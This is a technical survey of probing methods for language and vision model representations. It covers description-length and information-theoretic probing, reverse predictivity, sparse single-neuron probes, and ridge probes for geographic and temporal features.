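Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. Bob needs the probe as well, so the full description length includes the cost of the probe. One way to count this cost is to add up the bits needed to send the weights, with fewer bits for weights that need little precision. Another is the online code,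 which never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses this probe to send the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K classes and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

The code is short if the probe learns the concept from few examples.

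Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with a large MLP probe. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the description length, measured with an online code, was 96 kilobits for real tags and 515 for random ones. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). Across ten probe settings on the word vectors, accuracy was higher for random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for real tags in all ten. When they counted the weights directly in the description length, the training method also removed units the probe did not need. Of 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers, the first-layer probe kept 55 and 35 for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random tags.

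Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommended the opposite of restraint. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation R is known. A probe's expected loss in bits is never below H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. On this view there is no reason to handicap a probe. Whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy". They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing words is part of knowing a language.

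The same paper proves an awkward consequence of this argument. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentences do. We would therefore learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model. The same would be true for an untrained network that kept all sentences distinct.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore measured how much more information they could extract from BERT, an early transformer, than from fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector whatever its context. For parts of speech, BERT gave more information in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it gave more in all of them, but by at most 12%. In Turkish, their estimate for parts of speech was 0.13 bits lower for BERT than for fastText, although in theory BERT's activations cannot contain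 less information than the word alone. They attribute this to limited training data. In practice, then, even the strongest probe measures how easily information can be extracted, and they want a rigorous definition of that ease.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, let the data choose a different probe for each representation. Let P stand for a type of probe together with its penalty, and θ for its weights. They compute the Bayesian evidence,

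p(labels | activations, P) = ∫ p(labels | activations, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

where p(θ | P) describes which weights are plausible before seeing any labels. A squared penalty, for example, corresponds to a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. If the probe is too simple, no weights make the observed labels likely. If it is too flexible, it spreads its probability over many possible labellings and leaves little for the observed one. The researcher picks the P with the highest evidence, and compares representations by that highest value. Immer and colleagues call this value the inductive bias of the representation, so for them the term covers the activations as well as the learning method.

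In these experiments, nonlinear probes usually outperformed linear probes on tasks about words and pairs of words, which counts against choosing linear probes by default. Random vectors never outperformed trained representations. Linear probes also overfitted when the regularisation penalty was too weak, which is consistent with RAPTOR's gains from tuning that penalty.

Evidence and description length are closely related. By the chain rule of probability,

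log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

and with the sign reversed, the right-hand side is the length of an online code that updates the probe after every label. Voita and Titov and Immer and colleagues therefore measure much the same thing. They differ in that Voita and Titov compare representations with one fixed probe design, and Immer and colleagues give each representation the design that suits it best.

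Hewitt and Liang disagree with Pimentel and colleagues about what the MLP probe's mistakes show. The probe often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that a flexible probe combines cues that the model represents separately. Pimentel and colleagues took the same mistakes as a reason to use an even more accurate probe. That advice makes sense for someone who only wants a detector, provided that accuracy is measured on the kind of data the detector will be used on. For claims about what the model represents, the effort needed to extract the concept matters, and description length and evidence measure that effort more directly than selectivity does.

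None of these measures protects against spurious features, because a probe that relies on a spurious feature can have high selectivity, a short code and high evidence.

### Why random features allow a linear readout

High accuracy from a linear probe may not show that the network has learned the property being probed, because the network may perform the nonlinear computation that the probe cannot. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network, if the network is wide enough.

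Suppose the network computes d random functions of its input, ψ₁(x) to ψ_d(x). If a target z(x) is smooth enough, it can be written as a weighted average over all the random functions the network might have drawn, much as a sum of waves can reproduce a curve. Write βᵢ for the weight of the i-th function in that average. A linear probe that has only the d functions can use the estimate

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ βᵢ ψᵢ(x)

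This is a sample average over d functions, so its expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/d. That error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest value a function can take and R measures how complicated the target is relative to these functions. With K = 1 and R = 3, for example, 900 functions give an expected squared error of at most 0.01.

The result guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them from a limited number of labelled examples. It also gives no useful guarantee if R is enormous.

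### Reverse predictivity

To tell such a network apart from one organised around the concept, Kutluozen and colleagues also run the regression backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the concept z from the activation f, which gives the forward R². Reverse predictivity is the R² for predicting the whole activation from the concept:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E f‖²

W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constant, and E is the average over inputs. The result is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the concept explains. Suppose an activation has 768 coordinates with equal variance, where two equal two target quantities and the other 766 are unrelated to them. The forward R² is 1, but the reverse R² is 2/768, or about 0.003.

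They tested the idea in a simulation. Each input started as two random numbers, which 256 fixed random cosine functions turned into a more complicated pattern. A small neural network received the pattern, and a linear probe had to recover the two numbers from the network's output. In an untrained network, the forward R² approached 1 at a width of about 100. Networks trained to report the two numbers did no better on this measure, but the reverse R² separated them at a width of 1,024:

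| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |

Weight decay penalises large weights throughout the network, including those of the final linear layer, which outputs the two numbers. Like a ridge probe, that layer can use smaller weights if its input encodes the numbers along high-variance directions. But weight decay acts while the network is being trained, so it can also lead the network to encode the numbers along those directions.

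For a yes-or-no concept, the best prediction of an activation from its label is the mean of its class. If a share π of the examples is positive, the reverse R² is therefore

π(1 − π)‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / total variance

which makes it easy to see what the measure misses. In the earlier worked example, with a faint concept and a loud spurious sign that agreed with it 90% of the time, the reverse R² is 0.66, and over nine tenths of it comes from the spurious sign. If the sign were unrelated to the concept, the reverse R² would drop to 0.06, although a probe could still read the concept almost perfectly from the first coordinate. A high value can thus reflect a spurious feature, and a low value is compatible with a clean linear direction for the concept. Kutluozen and colleagues recognise that a low score rules out only their strict hypothesis, that the chosen concepts account for most of the variance.

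### From vision models to language models

All their tests on real models concern vision. For the main test, they generated images of four people and two animals in two drawing styles and probed for the figures' positions. Across six pretrained vision transformers, the forward R² was between 0.86 and 0.91, compared with 0.45 to 0.74 for untrained copies. The reverse R² was between 0.17 and 0.26, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the untrained copies. Pretraining had clearly added structure, but most of the variance remained unrelated to the positions.

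The forward comparison was sensitive to the ridge penalty. The untrained copy of DINOv3-B/16 reached a forward R² of 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with a tuned one. Its activations had much less variance than the trained model's, so the same penalty shrank its fit far more. A comparison with an untrained network can exaggerate what training contributed unless the penalty is tuned separately for each network.

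On simpler images, the untrained network could score higher than the trained one on the reverse measure. For pictures of a single 3D shape, trained and untrained copies of DINOv3-B/16 both had a forward R² of 0.96, but the reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained model, 0.67 for the untrained one and 0.84 for the raw pixels. Position, size and colour account for most of the variation in such pictures, and an untrained network preserves much of that variation.

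The random-features argument does not depend on the type of input, so in principle it also applies to language models. How much it matters probably depends on the concept. An object's position is visible in an image, whereas a city's latitude is not contained in its name. The activations of an untrained language model therefore contain little information about the latitude of unseen place names, apart from clues such as shared words and spelling. The argument matters more for concepts that are visible in the text itself, such as its language or topic.

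Untrained language models contain some information that probes can use. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.84 from a search for interpretable features in the coordinates of three language models. The same search on untrained copies gave 0.60 to 0.68, which the paper attributes to similarities between word vectors that survive the random layers.

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) combines this check with a simple baseline. Its probe predicts whether an AI agent's call to a tool uses the output of an earlier call. The positions of the two calls alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. Adding activations from the trained model raised it to 0.87, while adding activations from an untrained copy lowered it to 0.74. An MLP probe did no better than the linear one, much as Gurnee and Tegmark found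 for places and dates. Méloux and colleagues recommend further comparisons, such as randomising only some of a model's blocks, which can help show whether the concept was already present in the word vectors.

Kutluozen and colleagues expect reverse predictivity to apply unchanged to language models, including to the probes for space and time, but have not tested this. Low reverse predictivity would be unsurprising, because a language model has to represent far more than any one concept. A few residual-stream coordinates have extreme values and can dominate the total variance even when they are unrelated to the concept, which would lower reverse predictivity further.

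## Sparse probes on single neurons

Limiting a linear probe to a few neurons leaves it little capacity to memorise words or build a concept that the model lacks. It also shows which neurons carry the information. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used k-sparse probes to look for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on a mixed collection of text called The Pile. The models are all small by today's standards, ranging from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons.

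The features fell into ten categories: the language of a text, the programming language of a file, the source of a document, parts of speech, grammatical roles, word forms such as tense, surface properties such as capital letters, two-word compounds, elements of LaTeX documents, and facts about people. Each feature became a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is in French, and each layer had its own probes.

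### How the probes choose their neurons

The fastest method is the mean-difference ranking described earlier, which keeps the k neurons whose average activations differ most between the two classes.

This method scores each neuron separately, so it can pick neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose 60% of the athletes in a dataset are footballers and 40% are baseball players. Neurons A and B have activation 1 for every footballer, neuron C has activation 1 for every baseball player, and all three are zero otherwise. The differences in mean activation between athletes and non-athletes are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. For k = 2, the method picks A and B, so the probe misses every baseball player, although a probe on A and C could identify every athlete.

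Adaptive thresholding reduces this problem by weighing the neurons jointly. It fits a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty to a large set of neurons, keeps the k neurons with the largest absolute weights, then refits and repeats with smaller k. In the example, if the penalty is light, the first fit splits the weight for footballers between A and B, so C has the largest single weight. The cut to two neurons then removes A or B and keeps C. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to go from k = 256 down to k = 1. However, a neuron dropped at one step cannot return, even if it would have been useful in a smaller set.

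Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of k neurons and tries to prove that no other set is better. It trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss comes from examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The algorithm computes the lowest loss that a given set of neurons allows, and the same calculation gives a lower bound on the loss of every other set. It then tries the set with the lowest bound, adds the new bounds, and repeats until no remaining set has a bound below the best loss so far. Even with 50 candidate neurons, there are 537 million sets of eight, and the search often reached its one-minute limit.

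The table compares several methods by their F1 on held-out text at the best layer, averaged over models and features. Adaptive thresholding was not part of this comparison.

| How the neurons were chosen | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 8 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Weights of an L1-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

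The simple ranking did almost as well as the others. Eight random neurons reached an F1 of 0.755, so a score of 0.8 with eight neurons would be weak evidence that those neurons are special.

Ranking neurons by the F-statistic, which compares variation between classes with variation within them, gave practically the same scores as ranking by the raw mean difference. In the earlier example with a weak concept signal and a strong spurious one, a similar correction for within-class variation determined whether the probe worked. This comparison was unlikely to reveal such an effect, because every method chose from the 1,024 neurons with the largest raw mean differences in a layer (the top 50 for optimal sparse probing), and the test text came from the same sources as the training text.

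### Early layers: neurons that share word pairs

Models process "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase has a meaning that neither word has alone. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that detect such pairs. For each of 21 pairs, they collected 2,000 short passages ending in the pair and 8,000 ending in a different pair that shared one of its words. Many single neurons in the early layers separated the two kinds of passage almost perfectly.

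On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". A common way to interpret a neuron is to look at the passages that activate it most strongly. That would have been misleading here, because 16 of this neuron's top 20 passages in a sample of 10 billion tokens contained German words starting with "Schönhe".

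A few such neurons together can still identify a phrase. In the model with 1 billion parameters, three neurons in one layer all fire on "social security" but respond little when either word is paired with a different one. Each also fires on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample.

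Rough arithmetic shows why this can work. Suppose each neuron fires on one in 1,000 word pairs, independently of the others. Out of a million other pairs, about 1,000 activate any given neuron, about three activate two of the neurons, and most likely none activates all three. If the activations are of similar strength, a threshold that only three active neurons can reach will pick out the right pair. Also, only one word pair can end at a given token, so two word-pair features cannot be active at once, which is what caused the false positive in the earlier example with five features in two dimensions.

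Neurons would also respond to a mixture of phrases if the features lay along directions unrelated to the neurons. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of four early layers by random matrices and trained 1-sparse probes on the resulting coordinates. The 50 best neurons predicted the word pairs better than the 50 best random coordinates, which suggests that the neurons form a meaningful basis in these layers, as sparse probing requires.

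The case for superposition in these neurons is less direct. Superposition requires more features than neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues support this by pointing to the enormous number of names and phrases a model can recognise. They also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, as an idealised model of superposition predicts, but they concede that something else could cause this pattern. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably happens in the residual stream and not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and because a method for splitting up a model's weights finds fewer active components in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons.

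### Middle layers: neurons for context

Probes for the language or source of a whole text instead found single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that seemed to be dedicated to one context, such as French, code in the programming language Go, or US patents. Because these probes used activations averaged over a passage, Gurnee and colleagues also recorded the neurons' activations on every token. This let them rule out, for example, that the French neuron detects only French nouns.

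Such neurons may help disambiguate tokens. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron fires on it only in Go code.

The researchers tested whether the models use these neurons by fixing one neuron at zero and measuring the change in prediction loss. In the smallest model, removing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%. The largest model has 43 times as many neurons, so others may serve a similar function, but the experiment does not establish this.

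The neurons' activations also differ somewhat from the labels. The French neuron fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons do not fire on comments within code. A second, very rare use of a neuron is also hard to rule out, because a random sample of text may contain no examples of it.

### What changes in larger models

On average, sparse probes did better in larger models, so the information was concentrated in fewer neurons. This held for features such as programming languages and facts about people. Results for parts of speech and word pairs changed little with model size, and some of the simplest text features were more concentrated in the smallest models.

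Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes that have opposite effects as models grow. Larger models learn rarer features and may represent some of them with dedicated neurons. But a larger model can also replace one broad neuron with several narrow ones. For example, a small model might have a single neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting. The 1-sparse score for "capitals" would fall even though the larger model represents capitals in more detail. Comparing models with a fixed set of labels can therefore be misleading.

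### Why a score rises with k

Suppose a probe for athletes does badly when it uses one neuron and well when it uses several. The cause could be superposition, where several neurons each respond both to athletes and to unrelated things. But the model could also have a separate neuron for each sport, so that "athlete" is a union of narrower concepts.

If there are three equally common sports, the best single neuron detects a third of the athletes with perfect precision, which gives an F1 of 0.50. Two neurons give 0.80, and three give 1. One can distinguish this union from superposition by checking which neurons fire together, since under superposition each athlete activates several neurons instead of only the one for their own sport.

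Composition is harder to distinguish from superposition. A model could represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. Suppose each property applies independently to half of the people in the data. Any one of these neurons fires on every living female footballer, but they make up only a quarter of the people it fires on, so F1 is 0.40. Requiring two neurons to fire raises F1 to 0.67, and requiring all three raises it to 1. All three neurons fire together on every positive example, just as they would with superposition. The two cases differ on other text, where a neuron for women should respond to women in general, while a superposed neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated features.

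In the largest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for the names of athletes in particular sports, which fits the union explanation. When they averaged each neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary, most of these neurons responded to words about the sport in general. The ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

The researchers had expected to find a neuron that detects false statements, but sparse probes did poorly. Scores kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where accuracy reached 90% at the best layer. The researchers suspect that the probe was detecting a reaction to unexpected words rather than falsehood itself.

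### When the label and the neuron differ

Precision and recall can show that a neuron's concept is broader or narrower than the label. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for passive verbs, they found a neuron with high recall and low precision, which fires on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. A neuron for verbs in general had the opposite profile, firing on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Low precision can also indicate superposition, and all the word-pair neurons had higher recall than precision.

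These figures depend on which negative examples the researcher chose. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings.

For example, suppose a million tokens include 1,000 from paper titles and 1,200 from section headings, and the neuron fires on exactly these 2,200 tokens. Its precision for titles on the full text is 1,000/2,200, or 0.45. But a probing dataset might pair the 1,000 title tokens with 3,000 random tokens from the rest of the text, and only three or four of those would come from headings. Precision on that dataset is above 0.99. A larger random sample would not help much, because headings would be just as rare in it. The researcher needs to suspect that headings could be confused with titles and add them deliberately.

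### Missing neurons and missing causes

A sparse probe may leave out a neuron that matters if another neuron carries the same information in the training data. One remedy is to remove the neurons the probe picked, refit it, and repeat until the score drops. Gurnee and colleagues recommend this pruning for finding all the relevant neurons. The resulting list still covers only one layer, while a model may build up a feature over several.

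A good sparse probe also does not show that the model uses the neurons the probe reads. Removing the French neuron affected the model's predictions, but removing single neurons for a person's gender, occupation or whether they are alive had very little effect when the models classified people by these properties. The models may have computed these properties earlier and passed them to these neurons, or other neurons may have compensated for the removed ones.

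All the models also came from one family, and every feature was binary. Gurnee and Tegmark later found single neurons that track numerical features, namely the locations of places and the dates of events.

### The neuron basis in 2026

Gurnee and colleagues helped to establish the view that neurons are too tangled to study one by one. Several studies from late 2026 dispute this, mostly using newer models whose neurons have a different design. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two signals,

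a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

where g and u are learned weights and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers treat each sign, or pole, as a separate unit. This suits a linear probe, because the two poles move its score in opposite directions.

From preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations one counts. For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. A probe on this neuron would detect a narrow or a broad concept depending on its threshold.

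Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons gradually picking up new patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If this is the usual process, the phrases that share a neuron are related in ways a researcher can discover. These mixtures can still cause false positives, since a probe for "diy" on this neuron might fire on an unrelated word containing "iy".

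Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread. Its cooperating AI agents group a neuron's activations by meaning, and the resulting explanations match the activations better than explanations written in a single pass.

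Tigges and colleagues provide more systematic evidence for Cammarata's view. They traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations by these connections. For most neurons, one group accounted for all or nearly all of the neuron's effect, though some neurons had several unrelated uses. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a model given a description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so this test has the same weakness as the one for paper titles. A description that is too broad would also fit passages that don't activate the neuron, but random text contains few of these.

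The choice of comparison text also matters in mixture-of-experts models like the one that Tigges and colleagues studied. Their routers send each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. inneratom-ai found that neurons in an expert look unusually selective on the tokens sent to that expert. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. It is unclear whether this applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

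Unlike Gurnee and colleagues, Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

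The 1% figure is consistent with the word-pair neurons of 2023, because a neuron can add one concept at a time and still fire in many unrelated contexts, as the neuron for "John" does. Firing in unrelated contexts is a reason for a probe to use several neurons, as in the "social security" case.

The 2026 work strengthens the case for searching for concepts among neurons and for looking closely at the ones a sparse probe selects. It also supplies some of the causal evidence that probing lacks. For example, Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. But if a simple grammatical rule involves that many neurons, a 1-sparse probe is unlikely to capture everything the model uses for a more complex concept.

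The case for sparse probes as detectors is weaker. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons to detect harmful text, relying on descriptions of the neurons, the passages that activate them most and what they add to the residual stream, but no labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as trained classifiers. A k-sparse probe would have an advantage, because it can use labels both to choose its neurons and to set their weights. However, the falsehood result from 2023 suggests that for some concepts it would still not match a probe on all the neurons.

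## Ridge regression on places and dates

A probe on all coordinates can combine weak signals that a sparse probe leaves out, but those signals are harder to identify. Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 ridge probes are a good case for studying this problem because several researchers have since reanalysed the same data.

### Six datasets

The world map described earlier was one of six datasets. The others cover places in the United States, places in New York City, the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted ridge and MLP probes to all six in the same way. The table gives R² on held-out names at 60% of the depth of the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

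| Dataset | Names | Ridge, 7B | Ridge, 70B | MLP, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

In the largest model, the MLP probe gained at most 0.015 on any dataset and lost 0.047 on New York. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. An MLP probe can express nearly anything a linear probe can, so its lower scores reflect how hard it is to train on this much data. A better-trained one might have decoded more. But in *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) found that nonlinear probes consistently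 beat linear ones at locating cities. They used two older models with under 2 billion parameters and averaged the activations over a whole prompt, so the difference may come from the models or from the method.

The other datasets showed the same rise and plateau across layers as the world map. Larger models did better, and the Llama-2 models did much better than the Pythia models, perhaps because Llama-2 trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. The New York dataset had the lowest scores, as one would expect for a list of local schools, churches and bus stations. Adding a prompt that asked the model for the location made almost no difference.

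### Countries or coordinates?

A probe could produce a map by adding up country directions, even if the model had no map. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) calculated that predicting each place's location as its country's average position gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is higher than any score in the table. Knowing the country would therefore be enough to explain the results.

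When they held out whole countries to test this explanation, Gurnee and Tegmark measured proximity error, because an error of 500 km matters more on the US East Coast than in Siberia. Suppose there are 1,000 test places, and the predictions for 71 of them land closer to Lyon than the prediction for Lyon does. The proximity error for Lyon is then 0.071. Random predictions would give 0.5. For the other datasets, they held out a state, a borough, a century, a decade or a year at a time. These are the average errors for the largest model:

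| Dataset | Block | Block in training data | Block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

If the model had only unrelated country directions, the training activations would not vary along the direction for a held-out country. Ridge regression would give that direction no weight, and the probe would put all of that country's places at the same default position. The real probes did better than this, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. But the model could also have directions for larger regions. Using a direction for Scandinavia, the probe would put Swedish towns near Norway even if its training data included no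 Swedish towns. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that a hierarchy of such features could explain their results.

Barenholtz ran a harder test on Llama-2-7B by holding out whole continents. R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so the probe did worse than predicting the mean every time. The small errors for held-out centuries are also less impressive than they look, because most centuries have training data on both sides, so the probe only has to interpolate. When Barenholtz split the historical figures into five periods and held out one at a time, the median error was 97 to 133 years for the three middle periods, 337 for the latest and 509 for the earliest. Larger models might do better on these tests.

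The same study also looked at the order of places within each country. The correlation between predicted and true positions, after subtracting the country averages, was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Barenholtz then removed from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the country, and fitted a new probe to what was left. R² necessarily dropped to almost zero, but the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53.

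The activations therefore contain more local geography than the original probe used. The probe probably missed some of it because about 96% of the variance in the coordinates lies between countries, so getting the country right reduces its loss most. Any direction that helps with this also varies somewhat among places in the same country, which adds noise to their predicted order. A probe can perform poorly on fine detail because of its training target, even when the model represents that detail.

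Much of the coarser information is available without a language model. Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to static word vectors, which depend only on which words tend to occur near each other. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles gave 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. The article vectors have an advantage, because a language model has to identify the place from its name. Even so, their median error was 2,448 km, compared with 758 km for Llama-2-7B.

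### Other types of place, and fewer dimensions

A latitude probe could also combine one direction for the latitude of cities with another for the latitude of lakes. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out every name of a given type. In the largest model, the error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, and for historical figures it did not change. It rose most for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still ranked these works well, so most of the error probably came from a constant shift in the predicted dates. They never held out a dataset's most common type, such as populated places. The test also cannot rule out country features, which would apply equally to cities and lakes.

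Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only the k largest principal components. As k grew, the predictions soon ranked the names in roughly the right order, while R² rose more slowly. They argued that if space and time account for enough variance to appear in the top dozen components, the model must represent them explicitly. But according to Barenholtz, country identity accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations for places. Country features would therefore appear among the top components too.

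Principal component analysis is also an inefficient way to find a concept, because it ignores the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the first several components mostly separated types of name. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) instead used partial least squares, which looks for directions that vary together with the target. Its first direction is Xᵀy, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference of means. Seven partial least squares components predicted, with an R² of 0.91, the birth years that Llama-2-13B gave for well-known people. Across several properties, partial least squares needed 2 to 17 components, compared with 50 to 100 principal components.

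Even a well-chosen probe needs several dimensions to predict a year, although a year is a single number. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They prove that if how often two years occur together in text depends only on the gap between them, the principal components of the word vectors for years are waves along the timeline, some slow and some fast. A linear probe can approximate the year by adding these waves, and each faster wave improves its resolution. They derived this for word vectors and found similar shapes in large language models. The theory also fits Barenholtz's finding that word co-occurrence alone carries much of the information.

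### From a dense probe to single neurons

To find out whether Llama-2 uses these directions, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. When they projected the activations onto the weights of the closest neurons, the results tracked the true locations and dates for every type of name. The labels helped pick these neurons, but the neurons' weights came from ordinary language-model training. Gurnee and Tegmark treat the full probe as an approximate upper bound on how well the model represents a place or date, and a single neuron as a lower bound.

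One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When the model was given sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19", fixing the neuron at a range of values changed the decade the model predicted. This happened for all three works tested, a song, a film and a book.

The neuron probably does more than track dates. When Gurnee and Tegmark set it to zero on Wikipedia text, only two of the ten largest increases in loss were on digits of a year, and most of the others were on titles or names. Zeroing one of the location neurons mainly disrupted predictions about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna.

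Experiments that change the activation along a probe's directions give further evidence that the model uses them. Heinzerling and Inui added different amounts of their birth-year direction to the activations for 100 people. The stated birth year tended to rise with the amount added, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. But the directions were not very specific. Across all the properties tested, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property they meant to change and 0.58 for the others. Some of the effect on other properties is reasonable, since someone born later usually dies later. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the directions may also encode the size of numbers in general.

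Chen and colleagues changed GPT-Neo's activation for a city to make their probe's estimate of the city's location either more or less accurate, then asked the model for the country. Making the estimate less accurate reduced the model's accuracy by 50 percentage points, to almost zero. Making it more accurate added only 0.2 points, which they think is because the model was already close to its best. A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than a gain that the model uses the location information, because a large enough change to an activation can disrupt a model for unrelated reasons. In a related test, however, random changes had no effect on a separate classifier that predicted countries from GPT-Neo's activations.

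### The Manifold Probe

A ridge probe can find only what the researcher asks it to predict. If a model had a feature that was active for the 1980s and inactive for other decades, a probe trained to predict the year would not reveal it, because the year rises steadily across all decades. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced a method that learns the target as well as the weights. For activations xᵢ with known years zᵢ, the Manifold Probe minimises

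Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

over w, b and the function f. The first two terms are those of ridge regression, with f(z) in place of the year. The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. The function must also have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the training data, since otherwise f = 0 and w = 0 would give a perfect fit. The probe then looks for a second function, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For fixed penalties, a closed formula gives all of them at once.

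A second step finds the direction uₖ in which the activations move as the k-th function increases. This is a covariance, like the difference of means, whereas w corrects for other variation in the activations as LDA does. Adding up the contributions gives a point in activation space for every year:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

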